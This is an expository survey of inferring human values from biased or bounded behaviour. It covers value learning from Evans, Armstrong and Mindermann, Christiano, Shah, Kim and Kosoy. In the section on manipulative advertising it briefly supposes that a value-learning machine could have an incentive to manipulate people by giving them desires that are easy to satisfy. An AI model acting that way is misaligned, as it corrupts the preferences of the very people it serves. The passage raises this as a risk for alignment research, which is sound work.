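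An observer who knows what someone believes can learn what they want even from a plan that could never work. In an example from *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024), a user asks a household robot for tea and tells it to fetch a ladder and climb up to get the good tea leaves. The user thinks the robot can climb ladders, but it cannot. If it just made tea, it would use the poor leaves within easy reach. Instead, it can simulate the plan as the user imagines it. In the final state, the tea is made from good leaves and the ladder stands by the cupboard. Everything the user wants must be true in that state, including anything they forgot to mention. The robot can then ask the user which of these facts matter and find its own way to achieve them. Asking whether tea is all the user wants would not work, because the user has not thought of the ways the tea could go wrong.

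### Temptation and false beliefs

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, combine false beliefs with impatience. Their agents discount hyperbolically, dividing the utility of something d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. If k is 1 and each step is a day, an agent prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow (100 versus 55 after discounting), but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days (3.44 versus 3.23). When the thirtieth day comes, the agent changes its mind and takes the $100.

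Suppose someone with a k of 1 values donuts at 6 and a meal at a vegetarian café at 14. The nearest donut shop is 3 steps away. The café is 6 steps away, and the route passes another branch of the donut shop after 4 steps. At the start, the café is worth 14/7 = 2 to her and the nearest donuts 6/4 = 1.5, so she sets off for the café. At the door of the second branch, donuts are worth 6 and the café, 2 steps further on, is worth 14/3 ≈ 4.7, so she goes in.

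Evans and colleagues call such an agent naive, because it does not foresee its change of mind. A sophisticated agent would foresee the change and might take a longer route that avoids the donut shop. If that route were 8 steps long, the café would still be worth 14/9 = 1.56 at the start, slightly more than the nearest donuts.

The naive agent ends up eating donuts, but her route suggests that she didn't plan to, since she passed up a chance to eat them sooner. If the observer knows that k is 1 and that donuts are worth 6 to her, it can infer that she values the café at more than 10.5, or she would have gone to the nearest donut shop, and less than 18, or she would have resisted the donuts at the door.

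A false belief would also explain this route. She may have wanted donuts all along and not known that the nearest branch was open. Evans and colleagues asked 31 people to explain the route without telling them what the walker knew or liked. They mentioned false beliefs and preferences between the two branches more often than temptation, and these explanations were also more likely under the model. When other participants learned that the walker knew the area and had chosen the café before, they rated temptation as the most plausible explanation.

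In the last experiment, 50 people saw someone eat at the donut chain twice and at the café once, after taking a long route to the café that avoided a donut shop. The model gave a 59% probability that this person preferred the café, and 54% of participants agreed. A model without impatience inferred a preference for donuts, because the person chose them more often. This match between the model and the participants is not strong evidence for the model, since two nearly undecided observers would also agree this closely. The experiment also used human judgement as its standard, so it cannot show whether the judges or the model were right. Counting the undiscounted utilities as the person's preferences also assumes that giving in to temptation is a mistake.

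### Demonstrators who are still learning

People correct many of their mistaken beliefs by seeing what happens when they act on them. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, found that someone who is still learning can reveal more about their preferences than a noisy expert, so an observer does not always do better by waiting until the learning is finished.

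In their simplest example, an agent chooses between two buttons. Button A usually gives an apple and button B usually gives a banana, but with probability ε the fruits are swapped. An expert knows this, while a learner starts with no idea what the buttons do. Suppose each agent scores its favourite fruit at 1 and the other at −1, and follows the Boltzmann model with a β of 2. For each button, the learner uses the latest score it got, or 0 if it has not tried that button.

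| Chance of a swap (ε) | Expert presses the better button | Learner's second press fits its preference |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | 88% |
| 40% | 69% | 88% |
| 50% | 50% | 88% |

The learner's first press is random, so the observer learns nothing from it. But if the learner gets an apple and presses the same button again, it probably likes apples, and if it switches, it probably prefers bananas. This inference works however unreliable the buttons are, because the observer sees which fruit the learner is reacting to. The observer learns nothing from the expert's choices when ε is 50%, because the buttons then make no difference, but learns more from the expert when the buttons are reliable.

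Giles and Chan found a similar pattern in a larger grid world with 25 possible reward functions. Learners were more informative than experts when both chose noisily (a β of 2), and less informative when both chose reliably (a β of 10). In small randomly generated problems, each of a learner's attempts revealed less than one of an expert's, but all the learner's attempts together revealed more. An expert repeats nearly the same good behaviour, whereas a learner also reacts to outcomes that an expert would avoid.

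The observer has to know that the agent is learning. In the noisy grid world, an observer who assumed that learners were experts gave the true reward function a probability barely above its initial 4%, even after 181 attempts. The earliest attempts misled it most. An observer who knew that the agent was learning usually did much better, even with a mistaken model of how it learned. When one parameter of the learning rule was 0.5, for example, observers who assumed any value from 0 to 0.8 gave the true reward function a probability of at least 20%. All these learners were simulated, and each followed a simple rule of the general kind that the observer assumed.

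## Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from mistakes

Each method so far assumes something about the planner, for instance that it searches to a limited depth or leaves certain objects out. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that collecting more behaviour cannot replace such assumptions. Even an observer who knows what the agent would do in every situation cannot work out from that alone how the agent plans.

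The observer knows the agent's policy and how the environment works, and wants to find the planner and reward function behind the policy. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the policy if the planner returns that policy when given that reward function. Every reward function has a compatible planner, because a planner can return the observed policy whatever reward function it receives. The policy alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

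### Five explanations of two turns

The agent in the two mazes goes right in maze A and left in maze B. The first explanation below is the true one, but the other four fit its behaviour equally well. (An exit it has not found still counts as 0.)

| Planner | Reward function | Best way to help the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Searches three steps and takes the best option | Orange exit 10, blue exit 6 | Take it to orange in both mazes |
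| Perfect: takes the most rewarding action | 1 for turning right in A or left in B, 0 for any other turn | Leave it alone |
| Perverse: takes the least rewarding action | −1 for turning right in A or left in B, 0 for any other turn | Make it turn the other way in both mazes |
| Ignores rewards: turns right in A and left in B regardless | 0 for everything | Nothing makes a difference |
| Searches three steps and takes the worst option | Orange exit −10, blue exit −6 | Take it to blue in both mazes |

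Armstrong and Mindermann call the three middle pairs degenerate. Watching the agent in more mazes would not rule out any of the five pairs, because an observer can extend each one to any number of mazes.

A perfect planner could make both choices if it cared about turns as well as exits. The earlier observer who assumed perfect planning had to conclude that the agent was indifferent between the exits because that observer also assumed that the agent cared only about exits. An observer may exclude reward functions that value turns, but doing so is already an assumption about what agents value, and it does not rule out the last two explanations.

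Without further assumptions, a helper cannot guarantee a loss smaller than half the worst loss possible under any policy and reward function. Suppose one exit is worth 1 to the agent, the other is worth −1, and the helper doesn't know which is which. Taking the agent to either exit risks a loss of 2, and choosing by coin flip loses 1 on average.

### Preferring the simplest explanation

When several theories fit their data, scientists often choose the simplest. An observer could do the same, measuring the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest program that outputs them (their Kolmogorov complexity). This seems to favour the true explanation over the planner that ignores rewards. With a thousand mazes, that planner apparently needs a list of a thousand turns, while the true explanation still needs only a search procedure and the numbers 10 and 6.

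But the planner that ignores rewards can do without the list. It can contain the same search procedure, with the numbers 10 and 6 written into it, while the reward function stays at 0. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof generalises this trick. Running any compatible planner on its reward function produces the policy, and a little extra code turns the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs. If c is the length of the extra code and K is complexity, then

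K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c, for every compatible pair (p, R)

The degenerate pairs are therefore all within c of the simplest compatible pair. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also takes little code, so the first and last explanations in the table are about equally simple.

This alone doesn't show that simplicity is useless. A common way to turn simplicity into probability is to halve an explanation's probability for every extra bit of length. If the true pair were the simplest and a degenerate one were 20 bits longer, the observer would favour the true pair by about a million to one. To show that simplicity favours the degenerate pairs, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the true pair to be longer than they are, which they argue for but leave as a conjecture.

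They argue that a realistic account of a person's mistakes contains much information that the policy does not. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy includes what each person would pay, but a planner and reward function must also specify how much of each price came from the digits and how much from liking chocolate. People disagree about such questions, between and within cultures, and some change their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument. The conjecture is plausible for people, but less so for the agent in the mazes, whose true planner and values can be written in a few lines.

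The length of a program also depends on the programming language. A language could encode the true pair as "0" and make every other pair enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that basic operations, such as reversing a reward function, have short programs, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. Even small differences between languages can matter. A language with a short word for "maximise" and none for "minimise" will make perverse planners a few bits longer than ordinary ones, and another language may do the reverse. An observer who prefers the first language because agents usually pursue what they value is already assuming something about the agent.

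Physicists also explain events by two things, laws and initial conditions, and they could always replace both with a single law that produces exactly the events that occurred. This does not undermine physics, because physicists can set up an experiment with new initial conditions and check whether the laws still hold. An observer cannot run the equivalent test on a person, which would mean giving her a new reward function and seeing what her planner does with it.

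### What counts as behaviour

A policy covers what a person would do in every situation, including what she would say if somebody asked about her values, so interviews add nothing to it. However, it leaves out how she arrives at her choices, and Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker game to show that this can make a difference.

Alice has a full house, which loses to only one hand that Bob could hold. Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls instead of folding. Perhaps she wants the money and trusts the odds, or perhaps she wants to charm Bob by letting him win and takes his confidence as a sign that he has the one hand that beats hers. If Alice were a computer program, we could look at the code to see which explanation is right. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls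 if it is below a half. We could tell them apart this way only if the variable labelled "chance of winning" really represents that, which would be much harder to establish in a brain.

Watching Alice in other situations, for instance when Bob flirts with her or she catches sight of his cards, might also show whether she wants Bob or money. In his follow-up essay, *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong accepts that this works in practice, but argues that it works because we already assume a lot about how people behave. An agent could want Bob and still act in every situation exactly as a person who wanted money would. She would be a very strange human being, but we could not rule out this possibility from her policy alone.

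### The easy goal inference problem

Christiano poses a similar challenge, the easy goal inference problem. An observer with unlimited computing power has a table of what a person would do after every possible sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. The problem is "easy" only compared with the one real observers face, since they have neither the table nor the computing power. Christiano considers it wide open, and still very hard even if the person makes simple decisions in a toy universe.

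Better predictions cannot separate a person's values from their mistakes, because the table already predicts the person perfectly. The five explanations of the mazes also make identical predictions, but they differ on which turns were mistakes and so imply different ways of helping the agent. We can rule out an error model that predicts the behaviour wrongly, but if two models both predict it correctly, the behaviour cannot show which is right.

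Suppose someone buys a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement. She may now want the product, or the advertisement may have made her act against what she wants, and her behaviour fits both explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a machine that gives the first explanation even a small probability may have an incentive to manipulate her, because it could give her desires that are very easy to satisfy.

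Christiano thinks simple error models are good enough for narrow tasks that people do almost optimally, such as driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. A full model of human error may be no easier to write than a full model of human behaviour, and there may be no good answer to what a "perfect" version of a person would do. Christiano's best guess is that any principled answer to what the brain optimises would be something like reproductive success, which is not what we mean by a person's values.

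### Learning from how people judge each other

People often agree about what others want. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some normative assumptions about which parts of behaviour express values and which are mistakes. These assumptions cannot be derived from the behaviour itself. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of David Hume's principle that no description of what is the case implies what ought to be.

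*Figuring out what Alice wants* calls the problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice", and suggests extracting these assumptions from people and giving them to machines. For example, people mostly agree on whether someone is angry, and they mostly agree that being drunk makes people less rational. A machine that learned these assumptions could use them to infer anybody's values.

A reader of the essay objects that how people judge each other is as hard to identify from behaviour as what they value. If Ann tells a machine that Bob made a mistake, the machine needs a model of Ann's errors before it can decide whether to believe her. Ann is also a bounded agent, so she might change her mind about Bob if she had longer to think.

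Armstrong agrees that extracting the assumptions is no easier than extracting the values, but replies that both are possible if one looks inside the brain. People imagine situations and label some outcomes as better than others, and a machine could use these labels to work out their values. The reader answers that the machine would still have to decide whose values each label reflects. When Ann imagines what Bob wants, her brain represents his likes and dislikes as well as her own. The reader also expects most neuroscientists to say that they could not find such labels now or within ten years.

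Shared assumptions about a person's goal can help identify her mistakes, even when most people could not find them. Most people would agree that a chess player is trying to win, though few could say which of her moves lost the game. A machine given this goal can find the losing move by calculation. Identifying mistakes is harder when people disagree about the goal, or when nobody can calculate the best action.

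### Learning the planner from examples

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner from data by training a neural network to take a map and a reward function and return a policy. The data came from simulated agents in 14-by-14 grid worlds, each with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. There were six kinds of agent: one optimal, one short-sighted, two impatient, and two that were over- or underconfident that their moves would succeed. Each kind was simulated with and without Boltzmann noise, for a total of twelve.

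The researchers assumed that each agent planned the same way in all its worlds. This still allows a perverse planner with reversed rewards, so they tried two further assumptions. In one, the observer was given the true rewards in 7,000 of the 8,000 worlds, learned the planner from those, and used it to infer the rewards in the rest. In the other, the observer assumed that agents were close to optimal, so it first trained the network to imitate an optimal agent and then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the behaviour.

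They compared these with networks trained to plan like an optimal or a Boltzmann agent and then kept fixed, and with a network that learned the planner and rewards together from scratch. They scored the inferred rewards by how much true reward someone would earn by optimising them. They also tested how well each version predicted the agents' moves after the walls changed.

| What the observer assumed | Share of possible reward earned | Moves predicted correctly |
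|---|---|---|
| True rewards known in some worlds | 89.5% | 60% |
| Agent close to optimal | 86.4% | 61% |
| Boltzmann agent | 79.7% | 59% |
| Optimal agent | 67.0% | 59% |
| Only that the agent plans the same way everywhere | 2.6% | 69% |

(The figures are averages over the twelve kinds of agent.)

The network that learned from scratch predicted behaviour best but was almost useless for inferring rewards. It earned the same 2.6% for every kind of agent, so the rewards it inferred apparently did not depend on what the agents wanted. An observer who chose between these versions by how well they predicted behaviour would have picked the one that was worst at inferring rewards.

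The networks were also imperfect planners. When Shah and colleagues replaced the network with an exact calculation for a near-optimal agent, the inferred rewards earned 98.1% for the optimal agent, compared with 86.9% with the planner learned from known rewards. They concluded that the loss from using a neural network is far greater than the gain from learning the agent's biases. Their figures support this only for agents without noise, for whom the exact calculation averaged 96% and the learned planner 87%. For agents with noise, the exact calculation averaged 48% and the learned planner 92%.

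In an interview with Daniel Filan, Shah said he had expected knowing some of the rewards to help much more than it did. He also explained that assuming a single planner is less restrictive than it sounds, because a single planner could still treat every world differently. The method relies on the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions. A preference for simplicity can therefore help separate values from mistakes once other assumptions have excluded the degenerate explanations.

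To learn a real person's planner this way, an experimenter needs tasks in which the rewards are known. Filan mentions a technique from economics, paying people in lottery tickets. Two tickets give twice the chance of winning, so they are worth twice as much as one to anyone who maximises expected utility and wants the prize. An experimenter could place ten tickets at one exit of a new maze and six at the other, and might find that the agent misses the larger prize whenever it is more than three steps away. The observer would then know that a left turn in maze B is no evidence that the agent prefers blue. But this assumes that the agent searches as far for tickets as for the exits it cares about, and an agent that adjusts its effort to the stakes might not.

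### Keeping every reward function that remains possible

Sometimes an observer cannot say how an agent plans but has some idea of how well it does. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume that the observer knows an upper limit ε on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible result. They keep every reward function R for which

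best possible value under R − value of the demonstrator's policy under R ≤ ε

and which passes this test for all the demonstrators. The method needs no assumption about what form the mistakes take.

We can try this on the mazes. Suppose the agent cares only about the exits, and scale their values so that orange is worth x and blue is worth 1 − x. The true x is then 10/16, or 0.625. If both kinds of maze are equally common, the agent reaches each exit half the time and earns 0.5 on average. The best policy earns x or 1 − x, whichever is larger, so under the true values the agent falls short by 0.125.

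| Limit the observer assumes (ε) | Values of x that remain possible |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 only |
| 0.05 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| 0.125 | 0.375 to 0.625 |
| 0.5 | 0 to 1 |

Any limit below 0.125 excludes the true value. The correct limit allows it, but also allows values at which the agent would prefer blue. If a second demonstrator who shares the agent's values goes right in both mazes, and the observer knows that doing so falls short of the best choice by at most 0.05, the range shrinks to between 0.475 and 0.625.

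Kim and colleagues prove that if the limits on the demonstrators' shortfalls are correct, adding demonstrators never rules out the true reward function and never widens the range of possible ones. Under the remaining reward functions, the truly optimal policy can also come arbitrarily close to being optimal, even if no demonstrator is nearly optimal. This requires that the demonstrators together reveal enough about the task and that the limits are close to the actual shortfalls.

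They tested this in a grid world with 20 shortcut portals, where each demonstrator knew about only one portal. They measured error as how far the truly optimal policy fell short under the inferred rewards. This error dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with twenty, while the error of a standard method related to the Boltzmann model barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550. They also trained a small language model on answers from demonstrators who could each use only one of five arithmetic tools. With all five demonstrators, the model ranked a perfect answer above a slightly flawed one 75% of the time, while the standard method averaged 32% across the tests.

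In both experiments, the demonstrators had different gaps in their knowledge, so each could supply what others lacked. Agents who all stop searching after three steps have the same gap, so none of them will show the observer the way to the orange exit in maze B.

A reward function that gives every action the same value always passes the test, since nobody can fall short under it. Kim and colleagues avoid choosing it by assuming that some baseline policy is worse than the demonstrators' and selecting the reward function under which the demonstrators outperform that baseline most. The limits also exclude many perverse explanations, because an agent that reliably did the worst thing by its own values would fall far short. Both the baseline and the limits are normative assumptions expressed as numbers. If the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening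 them while checking performance on separate data. But if performance means predicting the demonstrators' behaviour, the observer faces Christiano's problem again.

### Conditions for a unique answer

Economists have long studied how to infer preferences from sequences of choices, in a field called dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the field's methods with those of machine learning. The economists' models assume that people maximise expected reward, and that their choices look random only because the observer cannot see everything they care about. Under the usual assumption about these hidden factors, the choices follow the Boltzmann formula.

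Even an observer who knows all this cannot work out the rewards from behaviour alone. With 10 states and 3 actions in each, a policy contains 20 independent probabilities, because the three in each state must add up to 1. These are too few to determine the 30 numbers in the reward function. A reward function that gives each action the logarithm of its probability always fits perfectly. Like the degenerate reward function for the perfect planner, it rewards the agent for doing what it does.

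*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out exactly how much remains unknown if the observer knows the amount of noise, the discount per step γ and what each action leads to. Two reward functions R and R′ then produce the same behaviour only if they are related by

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[h(s′)] − h(s)

where s′ is the next state and h can be any function of the state. The added terms work like a loan. Suppose γ is 0.9, and h is 5 in a certain corridor and 0 elsewhere. The agent receives an extra 4.5 for stepping into the corridor and pays 5 for leaving it on the next step, which is worth 4.5 at the time it enters. The two cancel out, so its behaviour stays the same. But if somebody rebuilds the corridor so that the same step leads outside, an observer who has mistaken the loan for a real reward will expect the agent to take that step for the 4.5.

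Rawat and Rust describe two ways to remove this ambiguity when the observer knows the agent's beliefs and how much it discounts the future. The first is to know the reward for one action in every state. A study of people reading serial fiction, for instance, set the value of quitting at zero. If that value is wrong, the model can still fit the behaviour perfectly even though its reward estimates are incorrect. The second is to watch the same agent in two environments where its actions have different enough effects, which determines the rewards up to a constant. An observer who knows the rewards can sometimes infer beliefs instead. One study inferred the beliefs of professional tennis players by assuming that a server wants to win the game.

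These conditions give a unique answer only because the observer has already assumed a planner. If the assumed planner is wrong, that answer can be false, as when the Boltzmann observer of the two mazes concluded that a reliable agent was indifferent between the exits. Watching the agent in more environments doesn't remove the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann identified.

Intervening may help reveal some biases. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) considers software that adapts to its users. If a user's bias depends on what she believes, as confirmation bias does, the software can reveal it by setting her rewards to zero for a period. Such interventions can fail when the bias is fixed, and the software may never be able to tell from her actions whether she is biased or is an unbiased user in a different environment.

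An observer can also assume less about an agent and learn less about its preferences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* shows that if an agent's total losses from learning grow more slowly than the time it has spent, the observer can in general recover only its preferred action in each state, not how it ranks the other actions. The observer can learn more by assuming that the agent follows the Boltzmann model, but a perfect Boltzmann agent would have to know the exact value of every action, which an agent with limited computation often cannot work out.

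### How much a limit on computation rules out

An agent's limited computation does not by itself rule out any reward function, even though the agent could not run every planner. A planner that ignores rewards can do exactly the calculations the agent does, so it stays within any limit the agent stays within. Because it ignores rewards, it is compatible with every reward function.

Armstrong and Mindermann also consider measures of complexity that count running time as well as length. The degenerate perfect planner need not do badly on these. It could find the most rewarding action by looking up the reward for each one, working out what the agent would do each time, but they show that a planner can instead recognise this kind of reward function and run the agent's policy just once.

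A limit on computation rules out some combinations of planner and reward function. If P ≠ NP, no agent restricted to polynomial time can choose the best selection in every knapsack problem. But such an agent can still be a perfect planner for a reward function that rewards whatever it does. Similarly, Echenique and colleagues proved that any consistent record of a shopper's purchases fits some utility function that is easy to maximise.

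Limited computation becomes informative when the observer also assumes something about how the planner uses rewards. Suppose the observer knows that the agent cares only about exits and takes either the best or the worst option its search turns up. With unlimited search, an agent who prefers orange and takes the best option goes right in both mazes. So does one who prefers blue and takes the worst. If the agent searches only three steps and counts an exit it has not found as 0, the two behave differently:

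| Option the agent takes | Value of orange | Value of blue | Turn in A | Turn in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 10 | 6 | Right | Left |
| Worst | 6 | 10 | Right | Right |
| Worst | −10 | −6 | Right | Left |

In maze B, the second agent compares 10 for the blue exit with 0 for the exit it has not found, so it goes right. A left turn in maze B therefore rules this agent out. To rule out the third agent as well, the observer has to assume that reaching an exit is better for the agent than reaching none.

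Other evidence, such as the response times and eye movements that van Opheusden and colleagues measured, can indicate how far a player searched and which options she considered, but not whether she was looking for the best one or the worst.

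## Defining what an agent far from optimal values

An observer can learn about an agent's values from response times, eye movements or even a complete brain scan only if the observer knows what makes one utility function, rather than another, the agent's own. If an agent always chose its best option, its utility function would at least have to be one that its choices maximise. The choices of an agent far from optimal do not maximise its utility function, so something else must make that function its own.

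### Best interpretation or inner state

One answer, interpretationism, is that an agent's values are whatever best makes sense of its behaviour. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that we can understand other people only by assuming that they are largely consistent and mostly right about the world. David Lewis imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl, and asked what then determines Karl's beliefs and desires. He answered that Karl's beliefs and desires are the ones that best satisfy certain general principles, such as that his actions should be reasonable given what he believes and wants. Lewis also thought that an interpretation should avoid attributing bizarre desires, such as wanting a saucer of mud for its own sake, even if they fit what someone does.

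According to *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so is useful for predicting its behaviour. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) uses the term "as-if agent" for a system that behaves as though it followed some formal theory of rationality. In the theory the paper develops, the agent acts as if it were trying to make some goal event as likely as possible.

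The other answer is that values are inner states that help cause behaviour, though behaviour may fail to express them. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* argues that all behaviour maximises some expected utility, but not all behaviour is goal-directed. An agent that contained an explicit utility function and maximised it would usually pursue goals, but people may not contain such a function. *Is strong coherence anti-natural* describes shard theory, in which values are heuristics that an agent learned because they were once followed by reward. Each heuristic has more influence in situations like those in which the agent learned it, so the agent's decisions may not all come from a single utility function.

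The two answers disagree about agents that would behave identically in every situation. If values are the best interpretation of behaviour alone, such agents must have the same values, and when an agent's whole policy has two equally good interpretations, there is no further fact about what it really wants. If values are inner states, one of these agents may want the orange exit and another the blue one, and an observer who knows only their policies has not found out which agent wants which.

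### The goal at which an agent is most intelligent

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, has proposed a precise form of interpretation: an agent's utility function is the one by which the agent counts as most intelligent. Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, measure intelligence by how rarely a random policy does as well as the agent:

g(U) = −log₂ P(a random policy does at least as well by U as the agent's policy)

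If one random policy in 1,024 does as well as the agent, g is 10 bits. Used alone, this measure would reward overly specific goals. A table, for instance, would score extremely high on the goal of being exactly that table. *PreDCA*, a summary of Kosoy's plan for aligning AI, therefore subtracts K(U), the length in bits of the shortest program for U. In this version, the likeliest utility function is the one with the highest g(U) − K(U).

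Soto (2022), in *Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA, distilled*, illustrates the penalty with Alice, who takes an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry and a tomato from a large basket, in that order. A utility function that rewards exactly this sequence fits her choices perfectly but takes a long description, while "pick red things" also fits them and is much shorter.

The result depends heavily on how we draw the random policies. Suppose we draw policies that choose each turn by coin flip and compare them with the agent that searches three steps ahead, which goes right 30 times and left 70 times in the hundred mazes. Nearly all the random policies reach the orange exit at least 30 times, so if the agent's goal is orange, g is almost 0. Only about one in 25,000 reaches the blue exit at least 70 times, so if its goal is blue, g is 14.6 bits. The two goals are equally simple, so this version assigns the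 agent a preference for blue, the same mistake that the Boltzmann observer made.

Drawing random policies by coin flips also lets the absurd goals score highly again, as a commenter on *PreDCA* pointed out. Suppose a program 1,000 bits long makes 10,000 choices between two actions. A utility function that rewards doing exactly what this program does is also about 1,000 bits long, and only one sequence of choices in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ satisfies it. Its score is 10,000 − 1,000 = 9,000, which a simple goal that the program pursues imperfectly is unlikely to match. Making short programs more probable than long ones in the random draw fixes this. The program then has a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so the absurd goal scores at most about 1,000 − 1,000 = 0.

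### Comparing the policy with the goal

Another formula of Kosoy's replaces random policies with a direct comparison of complexity. An agent has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if, for some utility function U and some prior ζ over environments, every policy that does at least as well has a complexity of at least C(U) + D(ζ₀‖ζ) + g. In other words, for a given U and ζ,

g = (complexity of the simplest policy that does at least as well) − C(U) − D(ζ₀‖ζ)

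C(U) is the complexity of the utility function. The last term measures how much the agent's prior adds to a general-purpose prior ζ₀, which favours simple environments. Kosoy measures complexity as a weighted sum of a program's length, the memory it uses and the logarithm of its running time. Because of the logarithm, searching every combination of n yes-or-no choices counts about as much as storing n bits.

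With invented numbers for a strong chess player, the formula gives:

| Utility function | Simplest policy that does as well | Utility function and prior | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 60 | 25 | 35 |
| Lose | 3 | 25 | −22 |
| Make exactly the moves she makes | 60 | 60 | 0 |

A very simple program can lose as often as she does, so a goal of losing explains her play poorly. A utility function that rewards whatever she does explains nothing either, because it is as complex as her policy. The formula excludes both the perverse planner and the perfect planner, which Armstrong and Mindermann could not rule out by simplicity alone.

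Running time matters because "the best policy for this goal" is a short description. If complexity measured only description length, an excellent policy for a limited environment would seem hardly more complex than its goal. Finding the best selection of items for a knapsack can take far more steps than adding up the value of one selection, so an agent that packs well must do more computation than evaluating its goal requires.

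Kosoy conjectured that sufficiently intelligent agents have well-defined values. On this conjecture, if an agent counts as that intelligent under two different pairs of utility function and prior, the best policy for one pair is nearly the best for the other. If true, this would limit the damage from choosing the wrong pair. Kosoy later thought the formal statement was false, though another version might work. The original conjecture also covered only agents above some level of intelligence, so it did not apply to an agent that is bad at everything it tries.

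The preference for simple utility functions may also leave out part of what people value. Soto describes the hope that it will filter out biases, on the assumption that a utility function that includes a person's mistakes is more complex than one that includes only their values. Another commenter on *PreDCA* gives a reason for doubt by comparing two utility functions for happiness. One defines happiness as certain chemical states of the brain. The other defines it as people would understand it if they were much wiser, which excludes keeping brains in vats. The second is probably more complex, but ordinary behaviour promotes both about equally, so the definition favours the first. A bias can also be simpler than a value, as with the rule "take whatever is nearest".

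The mathematical framework also restricts which values an agent can have. In Kosoy and Appel's theory, a utility function depends on which computations the universe runs, and running more of them can never make things worse. An agent therefore cannot consider any world worse than no world at all, although people apparently can. Kosoy and Appel call this odd, and leave open whether the theory is wrong, people do not fit it, or we should accept the conclusion. *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA* describes the approach as "betting everything on a specific mathematical formalization", and these cases show how much the results depend on the details of that formalization.

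### The homeopathic pill

In an online discussion with Christiano, Kosoy explained how such a definition could treat an agent's frequent mistakes as mistakes. The agent is ill and must choose between a conventional pill and a homeopathic one. Before it has thought about the matter, it is 90% sure that homeopathy is what works. It has seen a controlled trial that favoured conventional medicine, but has not worked out what the trial implies. When it has time to think, it realises that the trial and the truth must agree, and takes the conventional pill. (In this simplified world the trial is infallible, so the agent's uncertainty is logical.)

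Suppose the agent is ill 100 times and has time to think on 10 of them. It takes the homeopathic pill 90 times.

| What the agent might want | 90 hurried choices | 10 choices after thinking |
|---|---|---|
| The homeopathic pill | Fits | Does not fit |
| The conventional pill | Does not fit | Fits |
| Whichever pill works | Fits, given its 90% belief | Fits |

Kosoy's method assigns the agent the third preference. It therefore implies that the agent prefers the conventional pill in the actual world, even though the agent usually turns that pill down.

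The method does this by assigning utilities to logically impossible outcomes as well as possible ones. A hurried agent thinks it is probably in a world where the trial favoured conventional medicine and homeopathy works anyway. That world is logically impossible, so the agent's choice mainly shows how it would rank the pills there. After thinking, the agent considers only possible worlds, so the ten choices it makes then provide most of the information about how it ranks outcomes that can occur.

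A fourth explanation, that the agent wants the homeopathic pill when hurried and the conventional one otherwise, also fits all 100 choices. In an example this small, it is no more complicated than Kosoy's. It becomes more complicated only if the agent faces many illnesses and its choices after thinking keep following the evidence, because it would then need a separate clause for each illness.

The method also assumes that thinking leads towards the truth. Otherwise, the same choices could come from an agent that wants the pill that does *not* work. When hurried, it would rightly think homeopathy useless and take the homeopathic pill. After thinking, it would misread the trial, conclude that the conventional pill does not work, and take that one instead. Most people would find this interpretation perverse, but the choices cannot rule it out without an assumption about how thinking works.

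### Committees, overfitting and aliens

Christiano had asked what Kosoy's definition would imply for a committee. Suppose its two members each score the available plans:

| Plan | First member | Second member |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 10 |
| Z | 7 | 7 |
| W | 3 | 3 |

Kosoy replied that if the committee's policy is efficient, meaning that no other policy would be better for one member without being worse for another, its behaviour maximises a weighted sum of the members' utilities. A committee that chooses Z, for example, acts as if it gave both members equal weight. Christiano objected that this assumes away the difficulty, because almost no real committee has reached an efficient compromise. Suppose the committee quarrels and settles on W, although both members prefer Z. Then no positive weights make W the best plan. To learn what the committee "really" wants, we would apparently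 have to work out how its members would resolve the quarrel.

A further problem arises even if the committee chooses Z. Suppose a powerful helper can offer two new plans, one worth 100 to the first member and 0 to the second, and another worth 40 to each. If the helper weights the members equally, it picks the first plan, because the total is 100 rather than 80. The mathematician John Nash's bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the members' gains, would choose Z from the original list but the second of the new plans. Kosoy noted this mismatch and was unsure how serious it was.

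Kosoy gave the medicine example in answer to the objection about inefficient committees. Kosoy saw no difference in principle between an irrational committee and an irrational person, and proposed to model both as having limited computing power and a logical prior, which assigns probabilities to logical claims they have not yet worked out. In this model, a committee that settles on W has not worked out that it could do better. This explains why W is a mistake, but not whether X, Y or Z would correct it.

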